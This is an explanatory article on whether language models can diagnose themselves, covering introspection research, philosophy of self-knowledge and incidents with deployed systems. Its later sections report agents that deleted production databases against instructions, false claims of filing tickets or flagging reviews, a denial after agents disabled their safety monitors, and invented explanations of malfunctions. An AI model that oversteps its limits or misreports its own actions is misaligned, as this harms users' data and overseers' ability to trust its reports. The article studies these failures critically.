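# Self-diagnosis in language models: what it tests and whether it involves self-reflection

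## What self-diagnosis could mean for a language model

In engineering, self-diagnosis is a machine's test of its own parts. A personal computer checks its memory when it starts, and a car stores a fault code when one of its sensors fails. Engineers have built something into these machines that takes a measurement, and the machine's report is based on that measurement. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute likely continuations of a text. They usually give a diagnosis of themselves when people ask for one, but it is much less clear that anything in the model took a measurement.

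Suppose a user types "run a full self-diagnostic" into a chatbot and receives a list of results: memory integrity, language module and reasoning core all passed, response latency was 38 milliseconds, and no faults were found. The 38 milliseconds may be a reading from a clock on the server, or the model may have produced it because similar numbers tend to follow the words "response latency". The list looks the same either way, so judging it requires asking what produced it, which takes some knowledge of how a language model runs.

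### From the request to the list

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it computes. The model turns each input token into a vector, a long row of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on how models handle long documents, describes how every layer mixes information between positions in the text and within the vector at each position. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They are temporary and specific to one text, whereas the weights stay the same for every user. A forward pass is one run of the whole computation, from the input text to a set of scores for the next token.

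In a step called sampling, the software then picks a token, usually at random with odds that depend on the scores. It appends the token to the text and starts the next forward pass. "Passed" is a likely continuation of "Memory integrity:", and the model can produce the entire list in this way without any memory test taking place.

Layers combine information from different positions using an operation called attention. In each attention layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. For a later token, it compares a third vector, that token's query, with the earlier keys to determine how much of each earlier value to take in. The software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes "prefill", in which the model processes the prompt and fills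 the cache, from "decoding", in which it generates the reply and adds to the cache with each token. Information passes from one position in the text to a later one only through the cache and the words themselves. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) bases its experiments on this.

After its main training, a language model continues any text it is given, and it is as likely to follow a request with another request as with an answer. Developers change this by fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the model's weights. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. The company trained the model on example chats that people had written, then hired 40 contractors to rank its answers and trained it further towards the ones they preferred. Such training produces an assistant character that tends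 to give people what they ask for. This tendency may partly explain why a model asked for a diagnostic usually produces one and seldom replies that none exists.

Ordinary software around the model assembles the input text, runs the forward passes, does the sampling and shows the user some of the result. According to documentation from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, the input includes not only the user's message but also the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), every earlier message, documents and images, tool definitions and tool results. It also includes the output the model is generating, along with any reasoning it writes before its answer.

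### What the model can draw on, and what it cannot

Much accurate self-description comes straight from text in the model's input. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells the model which version of Claude it is, so if the diagnostic list opened with a correct model name, the model could have copied it. Details that look like inside knowledge can also come from the input. In September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison published a conversation about Claude's instructions in which Claude described blocks of text on memory, web search and file creation. These blocks come after the published prompt, and outsiders cannot look them up. Claude's answer is informative for the user, but its source is still text in the model's input. Even a model's past reasoning can be part of that input. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude can build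 on its reasoning from earlier turns when the developer's code sends that reasoning back, so a model's account of why it did something earlier may depend on whether the code does this.

The model can also draw on its activations, both those of the current forward pass and those in the cache. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) showed that cached activations affect what a model reports about itself. Four open models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, read a one-sentence document and answered a factual question, such as the capital of France. The researchers then edited each model's cache and asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Removing or replacing the stored entries for the document never changed the report. The researchers also replaced the entries for the question and answer with those from another run, which had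 the same question and answer but a different document. This changed the report every time, to match the other run. The model's document and the words of the question and answer had stayed the same, so the change must have come from the stored activations.

This is good evidence that a report can depend on something other than visible text, but, as Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that such reports are generally right, because they kept only runs in which the model had begun with the expected answer and the expected report. A model also doesn't necessarily use everything in its cache. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, a second copy of a model was trained to read the unmodified original's cache and recovered information that the original rarely retrieved.

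A language model needs a tool to get any information beyond the text and its activations. Its weights shape each step of the computation, but the model cannot read them as numbers, and a corrupted weight file would alter the model's list of passed checks without appearing in it. The model also needs a tool to access server logs, chip temperatures, the time of day and other people's conversations. The same is true of the user's earlier conversations, unless the software adds them to the text.

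Some facts about a model's own computation are also inaccessible to it. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) considers which expert the router ranked highest for a given word in layer 17. Anyone with full access to the computation can look this up. But ordinary training never gives a model the chance to observe its own internal states, and Geiping argues that it therefore cannot report them accurately. If a layer has 256 experts, a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. The routing can even change with tiny rounding differences that depend on which unrelated requests the server processes in the same batch.

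The list in the example looks weak by comparison. A model would need access to the hardware to test memory and a clock to measure latency, and language models have no part that corresponds to a "reasoning core".

### Four things that go by the same name

People use "self-diagnosis" for at least four different things, and the list of passed checks could come out of any of them.

| What people call self-diagnosis | What does the measuring | What it measures | How the result could be wrong |
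|---|---|---|---|
| Text that imitates a diagnostic report | Nothing | Nothing | Any line may be false; a true line is luck, or comes from the prompt |
| A program that the model launches and whose output it reads | The program | Whatever the program checks: files, settings, response times, test answers, weights | The program misses the fault, or the model misreads or misreports the output |
| The model's own report, with no tool | The model's own computation, if anything does | Its current or stored activations | The report does not depend on the state it describes, or depends on it only some of the time |
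| An outside instrument that reads activations | A probe (a small classifier) or a similar device | The property for which engineers built it | It responds to something that merely accompanies the property, or finds information the model never uses |

If the model has no tools attached, the example list is almost certainly an imitation of start-up logs, service reports and the science-fiction computers that announce that all systems are normal. A model that has learned the form of such reports can fill it in, and people have documented deployed systems inventing reports of this kind. A list that reports no faults may well be correct, because servers work properly on most days, but the model would probably produce the same list on a day when something broke.

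Suppose the user makes the same request of a chatbot that has a tool. This time the model requests a program that compares the weight file with a known fingerprint, sends the server twenty arithmetic questions and times the replies. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the model emits a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result comes back into the conversation as text. The model receives only the tool's description and its output. The list might now read "weight file matches, 19 of 20 answers correct, median reply 412 milliseconds", and the user can check the log to see whether the program ran. If the log contains no such request, the list is still an imitation, even if its numbers are precise.

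Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a check of this type, which the user runs by typing `/doctor`. Anthropic describes it as an automated check of installation, settings, extensions and context usage, all of which belong to the software around the model. It does not examine the model's weights or activations. Anthropic's *Commands* classes `/doctor` as a "skill", meaning a prompt handed to Claude, and *Extend Claude with skills* contrasts skills with most built-in commands, which execute fixed logic. In a skill, the model uses its tools to do the work, so errors can come from its choice of checks and its summary of them as well as from the tools.

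A fixed check can mislead too. The related command `claude doctor`, which the user runs outside a session, shows file search as "OK" on a Windows machine running Linux tools even when slow disk access makes searches return too few files. Anthropic notes that search still functions then.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious case so far. The researchers copied an open model with 27 billion weights and overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 of the copy's 64 layers with strong random noise. The copy could no longer solve any of the test problems. They then gave the original model tools for reading the copy's weights and activations, editing the weights and running tests, and told it only that some values were corrupt. The model first tried editing the earliest layers, which did not help. It then compared the largest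 weight in each relevant matrix with the median. The largest was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most 163 times in the others. The model identified the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values. After this repair, the copy scored 33% on problems it had not seen, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

The model correctly identified the main fault but overestimated its extent. It had also capped values in 19 healthy matrices, and when Fan and colleagues applied only its change to the damaged one, accuracy rose to 55%. Smaller models of the same family, with the same tools, repaired nothing. The model doing the examining was intact throughout and was diagnosing a damaged copy of itself. A model with the noise in its own layer 30 probably could not have written the code.

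A model without tools might answer the request by saying that nothing in its processing seems unusual. This answer could be a report based on the model's activations, or it could be imitation, since training text contains many descriptions people give of their own minds. The wording alone can't show which it is. The test is whether the answer would have been different if the activations had been different, though researchers and philosophers require more than that before they call it introspection.

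To test whether a model's report about itself rests on its internal states, someone has to change its activations and ask it about them. In Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), researchers added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations while it ran, then asked whether it detected anything. Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Anthropic concluded that some of the answers rested on internal states, but that in many other cases the models were making things up. A user who sees only the model's answer can't tell which kind it is.

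An engineer with access to the activations can check for a disturbance without relying on the chatbot's report. The engineer can train a probe on runs with and without a disturbance, then apply it while the model answers. The probe might detect a disturbance in the same run in which the chatbot lists every check as passed. Ferrara (2026) found a similar difference in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Eight open models did no better than chance when asked whether their computation had been altered, while probes reading the activations of two of them detected the alteration with 75% and 95.8% accuracy.

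Calling this self-diagnosis stretches the word, because the model has no access to what the instrument finds. Geiping makes this point about external decoders in general, and adds that a probe is itself an interpretation, which its builders calibrate on data and which can be wrong. Software could paste the reading into the conversation, but the model would still have to interpret it. The model that Fan and colleagues tested requested the damaged copy's activations and received accurate numbers, rising from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last. It misinterpreted them and wrongly suspected the earliest layers.

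## What separates self-reflection from running a command

When a personal computer starts, a small built-in program checks the memory by writing a pattern of ones and zeros, reading it back and comparing the two. If they differ, it shows an error code. The computer has tested itself in that one of its own programs did the testing, but few people would call this reflection. The program handles the memory chips like any other hardware, and it would do the same job on another computer.

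Programmers use the word "reflection" for a program's ability to examine itself, which comes closer to what people wonder about in language models. An ordinary program uses the values it holds in memory. A currency converter, for example, multiplies a price by an exchange rate. A reflective program can also get descriptions of those values and act on them. It could check the type of the exchange rate, find that it is stored as text, and convert it to a number before multiplying.

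*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies this contrast to language models. A model's output always depends on its activations, even when it only labels a film review as positive, and no one takes that as a sign of introspection. The paper's question is whether a model also represents its activations as its own states, and whether its reports about itself come from such representations.

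Reflection in the programmer's sense takes only a few lines of code, which run on command every time. So a program, at least, can reflect while executing an instruction.

### Reflecting on request

A model that describes its state because a user typed "run a self-diagnostic" is following an instruction, but that doesn't rule out self-reflection. People often introspect on request, for instance when a doctor asks whether a pain is sharp or dull. Early experimental psychologists relied on introspection on request. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), Wilhelm Wundt reportedly gave no credit to observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, and Edward Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual for students.

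The same entry lists the conditions that philosophers place on introspection. Introspection must aim at knowledge of one's own present or very recent mental states. Many philosophers add that it must be fairly direct, detect a state that already exists, and take some special effort. Learning that you are angry by seeing your face in a mirror doesn't qualify. None of these conditions rules out introspecting on request, and a request could prompt the special effort.

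A request does not guarantee that the answer comes from introspection, however. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that position had mattered when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

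Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what. Their most direct evidence is a study in which 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them without its description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. An outsider could therefore have guessed everything in the readers' accounts of their own reactions. Psychologists use the term confabulation for a plausible account that is not based on the workings it describes.

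The studies have limits, most of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and people might have done better if they had been coached or interrupted in the middle of a decision. The studies also concern the causes of judgements, and Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know their current sensations far better than they know those causes. Other psychologists, including Ericsson and Simon, were more optimistic about verbal reports in general. Ericsson and Simon modelled how people produce such reports and used the model to identify when those reports are reliable (Von Eckhardt, 2017, *Introspection, psychology of*).

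A person who answers "why did you choose that?" may be introspecting or theorizing, depending on how they produced the answer. The same criterion applies to a language model.

### Inferring a state from one's own output

Language models produce accounts that resemble confabulation. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, ending with reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan regard the account as mimicry of human writers.

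They find a second example harder to dismiss. It concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. If two tokens have scores *a* and *b* and the temperature is *T*, the first is exp((*a* − *b*)/*T*) times as likely as the second. When *a* − *b* is 2, the first token is about 55 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5 and about 3.8 times as likely at 1.5. The division happens after the forward pass, so the temperature can affect the model's later activations only through the tokens that the software picks.

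When Comșa and Shanahan directly asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one. They then told it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from the sentence. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5 it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan offer these as illustrations and note that the model's judgement was not always right. They count the correct answers as introspection under a "lightweight" definition, by which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Here the temperature influences the style of the sentence, and the model reasons from that style to its report.

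Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. The person correctly says that they have a fever. The lightweight definition counts this as introspection because the answer depends causally on their body temperature, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer just as well. Song and colleagues therefore propose a "thicker" definition that requires a form of privileged access. On this definition, a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the system's internal states than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger, which a person feels but others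 have to infer.

They also tested the temperature example. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*) at settings from 0 to 2. The prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second test, each model judged its own temperature no better than other models did when given the same prompt and sentence, and accuracy was no better than guessing.

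In the second test, the model that wrote the sentence had no advantage over an outside reader, which counts against calling its performance self-knowledge. The test included the sentences whose style the prompt had dictated, which made the task very hard, so it doesn't rule out reading a temperature from freely written text. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could do the same reasoning in a hidden monologue, but that wouldn't give it an advantage either, since a third party could also prompt the model for a sentence and judge the result.

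The thicker definition is difficult to apply to language models because someone with a copy of a model can run it on the same text and get the same activations with about the same amount of computation. A third party can't do this with a person's mind, because they have a different brain. Geiping acknowledges that the comparison is harder to make precise for systems that people can copy. One remedy he mentions is to restrict what the outsider knows, for example by withholding the model's training data.

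### Criteria for a genuine report

Jack Lindsey, who ran Anthropic's experiments with added concepts, excludes the temperature guess more directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model says that it knows something it doesn't know |
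| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, because it learned the phrase in training |
| Internality | The state influences the description inside the model, without a detour through text the model has already produced | A model infers from its own strange replies that a user has got it to ignore its safety training |
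| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its own state before or while it reports it | Researchers stimulate the activations behind the word "love", and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love" |

The temperature guess fails the internality criterion because the model bases it on reading its own sentence. The "love" example meets the first three criteria but shows why Lindsey wanted a fourth. The model had to put some word after "about", and the stimulated neurons made "love" the most likely word. The model could have produced it without first registering that it was thinking about love.

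Lindsey did not demonstrate metacognitive representations directly, which he calls an important limitation. He looked for indirect evidence by choosing questions that a model can't answer just by naming the concept. For example, an impulse to say "love" does not by itself lead a model to answer "yes" when researchers ask whether it notices any unexpected thoughts. He argues that something in the model must first have recognized the impulse, or at least recognized that it was unusual. He also treats introspective awareness as a matter of degree, so a model might have it for only some of its states and only in some contexts.

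Other papers have adopted the criteria, including *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026). Reports that a model has been trained to give may still not meet the fourth criterion. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) acknowledges that the reports it studies are so far direct translations of a state, and that one could call such a model "simply a probe".

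Singh and colleagues set two necessary conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first, privileged access, requires a report to depend on internal states beyond what the input provides. This is stricter than internality because it also excludes clues in the user's prompt. The second, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a representation, such as "my answer was a guess", that is about another, task-related representation.

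A system can have privileged access without any second-order computation. If someone asks a model whether its answer to a sum would be even, the model could compute the answer internally and check the last digit. An observer who saw only the prompt would not know the model's answer, since the model might get the sum wrong in some peculiar way. But the model's computation would be about a number rather than about its own thinking.

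### A rule that reports its own alteration

Singh and colleagues use a simple rule to show how little a correct report can prove. The rule measures the norm, or length, of an activation vector and prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the norm at some layer is normally 100 and the threshold is 110. A researcher adds a concept vector with a norm of 60 at right angles to the original one. The new norm is √(100² + 60²), or about 117, so the rule prints its sentence. The sentence is accurate and grounded, because the rule would have printed nothing without the addition. The influence is also internal, so no one could have learned of it by reading the prompt. The rule even correctly answers the kind of indirect question Lindsey relies on, since "altered" is not a translation of the concept the researcher added. Yet the rule has no notion of alteration.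 It prints the word because a programmer put it there, and training could link a high norm to the same sentence in a language model.

More varied trials would expose this rule. An odd prompt might push the norm to 120 with no intervention, and the rule would give a false alarm. Adding a concept vector that points partly against the original one can leave the norm at exactly 100, and the rule would then miss a real alteration. A representation of the alteration itself should give the right answer in both cases. Singh and colleagues would also expect a representation of "my processing is abnormal" to respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model to use it, for instance to hedge an answer. Their experiments varied the trials in a related way, and several open models wrongly identified a strange prompt as an intervention.

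The philosopher William Ramsey uses the example of a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes because its two metals expand at different rates. Calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little to saying that it bends, unless some larger system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes a representation from a reliable detector, and Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test. One could also object that any monitor, in a brain or a model, presumably consists of parts about as simple as the threshold rule, so finding such a part doesn't show that there is no monitor. This objection seems right, but their argument is mainly about the burden of proof. If an ordinary feature detector explains a model's report, the report is no reason to credit the model with anything more. Singh and colleagues want evidence about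 the model's internal organization as well as its answers.

### Rival accounts of self-knowledge

The requirement for second-order representation comes from one family of philosophical theories. David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain", which produces, for example, an awareness of pain that is distinct from the pain itself. William Lycan defended a similar theory of an inner sense. In a version by Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, a mechanism copies the content of a desire, attaches "I desire that" to it and stores the result as a belief. A language model could in principle meet the requirement with a mechanism this simple.

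David Rosenthal replaces the inner sense with a higher-order thought. In his view, a person is aware of being in a state by having a thought about being in it. One reason to prefer this view, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that no sense modality exists for perceiving one's own mental states, so talk of perceiving them may be little more than a metaphor. Lindsey notes that "higher-order thought" is another name for the metacognitive representation in his fourth criterion.

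Peter Carruthers holds that people know their own beliefs and desires by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others, though they can introspect their inner speech and mental images. If he is right, a model that infers its temperature from its own sentence does something close to what people do. Comșa and Shanahan place their definition among accounts of this kind. Singh and colleagues reply that such accounts are easier to satisfy and do not motivate the claims that introspective awareness has emerged in language models.

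Alex Byrne argues that people often learn what they believe by looking at the world. He proposes the rule "If P, believe that you believe that P." Someone who wonders whether they believe it is raining can look out of the window. A model could likewise answer "do you believe that Paris is the capital of France?" by working out what the capital of France is. Its answer would usually be correct, even if it didn't inspect its activations. This method is not much use for self-diagnosis, because no fact about the world outside the model settles whether someone has altered layer 30.

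Sydney Shoemaker denied that introspection is a sense. If it were, he argued, it could fail completely, as sight does in blindness. A rational person could then be "self-blind", having beliefs but able to discover them only by watching their own behaviour. Such a person could have good evidence both that it was raining and that they did not believe it was. If they asserted both, they would not understand what belief is. If they reliably avoided doing so, nothing would distinguish them from anyone else, and they would not be self-blind. Shoemaker concluded that beliefs are not independent of our awareness of them in the way that a tree is independent of our seeing it.

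This argument is weaker for faults than for beliefs. A damaged layer exists whether or not the model reports it, and an engineer can confirm the damage. Geiping accepts that introspection is not a sense and instead uses "proprioception" for a model's trained reports of states that an outside observer can verify. In people, proprioception is the sense of where the body is, and it depends on receptors in the muscles. Self-diagnosis is more like proprioception than like knowing one's own beliefs.

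None of these criteria settles whether a system is conscious, so the question would remain open whether a model passed or failed the tests described here. Armstrong, Lycan and Rosenthal did develop their accounts as theories of consciousness, so on their views a second-order representation would matter to the question. But other theorists require only that a state be poised to influence decisions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*. The entry separates such functional questions from the question of phenomenal consciousness, meaning what an experience is like for the one who has it. Comșa and Shanahan write of "internal states" instead of "mental states" to avoid implying consciousness, and Lindsey says his experiments do not address subjective experience.

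### When the faulty part writes the report

Even a model that met all the criteria could misjudge its own condition, because the fault might affect the part that does the judging. The philosopher Auguste Comte raised a related objection to introspection in 1830. He argued that a thinker cannot split in two, with one half reasoning while the other observes, because the same organ would have to do both. William James and others replied that people can observe a thought just after it has happened. A language model can do something similar, because later forward passes read the activations stored in its cache. But this only avoids the problem of disturbing a process by observing it. Earlier and later passes use the same weights, so a fault in the weights is present in both.

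Brain damage can cut people off from information without giving them any sign that something is missing. People with Anton's syndrome are blind and deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Michael Gazzaniga's experiments with patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. He showed the instruction "laugh" only to a patient's right hemisphere, and the patient laughed. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not received the instruction. When Gazzaniga asked why he had laughed, the patient didn't say that he didn't know. He joked about researchers who come to test people every month for a living.

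A frozen processor can't signal that it has frozen, so many machines contain a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that restarts the machine unless the processor regularly resets the timer. Fan and colleagues similarly used an intact language model to examine a damaged copy.

Subtle faults in a language model are more troublesome than severe ones, which may be obvious to everyone. If training has made a model overconfident, the model will probably also be too confident that its judgement is sound, and it will say so fluently.

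Passing a self-check is weak evidence that a model is healthy if the fault also distorts the model's report. For example, a fault might affect 1% of models, while 99% of healthy models pass the self-check. If the distortion lets 95% of faulty models pass too, a pass lowers the probability of a fault only from 1% to about 0.96%. If an independent check passes the same share of healthy models but only 5% of faulty ones, a pass lowers the probability to about 0.05%.

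## What deployed models do when asked to check themselves

On August 11, 2025, the social network X suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok was back within half an hour, and users asked it what had happened. According to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), its explanations conflicted. In one, Grok said X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, and it accused Musk of "censoring me". Al-Sibai counted three main claims about the cause in *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*. AFP found no official explanation, so one of Grok's may have been right, but users could not tell which.

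A month earlier, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs for its users. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze in which it was supposed to change nothing. In Lemkin's account, which LatestLY quotes, the agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was "impossible in this case" and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback that covers "any database changes", so the correct answer was available outside the model.

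Both systems gave wrong or contradictory accounts of their own situation. Grok had no obvious way to find out why X had acted, but the Replit agent could run commands, and someone could test its claim about its platform by trying the rollback.

### Events outside the conversation

A suspension happens in X's account system and is not recorded in the model's weights or activations. Unless the surrounding software puts a notice in the input or gives the model a tool to look up the decision, the model can only produce a plausible reason. It samples its answer to each user separately, so different users can easily get different reasons.

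ChatGPT misled Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, about the same gap between a model and the systems around it. Over about 300 hours of conversation, it convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the fate of the world depended. When he realized that ChatGPT was feeding a delusion, he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and marked the conversation for human review.

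None of this was true, as Nolan (2025) describes in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. The researcher, Steven Adler, had worked at OpenAI for four years and understood that ChatGPT had no such ability. But the chatbot's messages were so insistent that he began to doubt this and asked the company, which confirmed that he was right.

OpenAI uses programs separate from ChatGPT to check conversations automatically. According to Futurism, Adler explained that ChatGPT cannot trigger a review or see whether those programs have flagged anything. He also told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect how excessively ChatGPT was agreeing with Brooks, but that their signal was not connected to the company's other safety measures.

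Separate software can even decide which model answers. OpenAI explains in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), its announcement of a programming model, that it may automatically send requests with a raised cybersecurity risk to an older model, GPT-5.2. If a user then asks "have you switched models?", they are asking about a decision that neither model made. GPT-5.2 could answer correctly if the software gave it information about the switch. Otherwise, it might give whatever name its instructions or training suggest.

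Agents that act through tools are better able to check what they did, because their commands and the results usually stay in their input, but their reports can still be wrong. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI agent wrongly told a programmer that it had not made a change to its monitoring. A missing record explains this denial less well than it explains Grok's answers.

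### Answers that fit the question

A model without the relevant facts can still imitate its training text, in which incident reports name a root cause, support staff write that they have escalated a ticket, and people describe how long a job took. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 wrote to one user that it had needed a whole weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. A person might well have needed a weekend, so the claim makes sense as an imitation of what a person would write.

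Training to please users is another likely cause. KIRO 7's *A customer service bot said it filed this man's help ticket* reports that in 2026 Daniel Fisk Bennett, a video maker, was trying to change the name on his Facebook page so that he could get paid. Facebook's support chatbot claimed to be passing his problem to a human. When he asked whether it really was, it insisted that it was and gave him a case number. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that if a made-up ticket number satisfies people, it is a "fully valid solution" by the measure that the chatbot's training optimizes.

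Her explanation fits the case number better than it fits o3's weekend, because few users would be more satisfied to hear that a job had taken days when it had taken seconds. Imitation and training to please probably both contribute, and we can seldom tell from a single false statement which mattered more.

Fisk Bennett later asked the chatbot whether it had claimed to create a ticket "just to satisfy that query". It replied "Yeah, kinda" and said it had generated a fake case ID "to play along". The question contained the accusation, so agreeing was an easy continuation, though the headline called the reply an admission of lying. The chatbot may well have been right that no ticket existed, but nothing in the exchange indicates that it checked a ticket system before either answer. A leading question doesn't fully determine the reply, however. When Fisk Bennett first asked, he said he felt he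 was "being lied to", and the chatbot denied it.

*ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, tested the effect of suggestion with a premise that was certainly false. The prompt reminded ChatGPT of a conversation in which it had supposedly urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, because giraffes are popular with people of all ages. ChatGPT's apology can't have come from reflecting on having given this advice, because it never gave it. The post mocks journalists who ask chatbots to explain or apologize for their conduct and then take the answer seriously.

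A model's answer is harder to judge when the misconduct was real, because parts of its confession may be accurate. In April 2026, a programming agent from Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups. When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken.

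If the rules and the deletion command were both in the agent's input, it could compare them and correctly list the rules it had broken, as could anyone else with the same text. The list would not explain why the agent issued the command, and it could draw attention away from other causes. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems. The hosting company let a single request erase a database and its backups without confirmation, and broad permissions let the agent reach data outside the area where it was working.

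The Replit agent's account contained a similar mixture. The agent wrote that it had run unauthorized commands and that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A log could confirm the commands and the empty results but not the panic, which is the sort of reason a person would give after a disastrous mistake. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study also explained their choices with reasons that an outsider would have found plausible.

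A model can invent a cause for its own malfunction. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. Finextra's *AI agent running vending machine business has identity crisis* describes how the model invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of a partner company, then promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When people pointed out that it was an AI and couldn't do this, the model claimed it had been told that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. Nobody had made such a change, so an engineer who believed the claim would have looked for the wrong cause.

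### When an agent runs real checks

Suppose a coding agent starts making careless mistakes, and the programmer runs its health check, such as Claude Code's `/doctor`. The command tests the installation, so it might find a broken extension or a context window nearly full of old material, either of which could explain the mistakes. If it finds nothing, the model itself may still be at fault, or the company may be serving it with the wrong settings, which the company would have to run its own tests to find.

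Laboratories have given models much larger diagnostic jobs. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", because staff used early versions to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. The examples are closer to ordinary engineering than to self-examination. Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run and to track patterns throughout it. When users ran into strange behaviour, engineers used it to find faults in how the surrounding software assembled the model's input. It also helped them find out why the software too rarely reused stored results.

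In another example, a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex completed per turn. The model wrote several simple programs that search text for fixed patterns. Such a program might count the replies in which a user writes "that's wrong". The model ran the programs over all the session logs to estimate how often it had asked for clarification, how often users had responded positively or negatively, and how far each task had progressed. It then wrote a report. OpenAI concluded that the model made more progress per turn and asked fewer clarifying questions.

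Codex could do these jobs from code, logs and scores, without introspection. A human engineer or another company's model could have done the same work with the same files, so the work is not evidence of the privileged access that Song and colleagues require for introspection. The model reading the files also wasn't necessarily the one being examined, since early versions worked on the training and deployment of later ones.

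Introspection would be a poor way to find some of these faults. If the software drops a paragraph from the model's input, the model receives the shortened text and may have no sign that anything is missing. An engineer, or an agent with access to the code, can compare the text the software should have sent with the text it sent.

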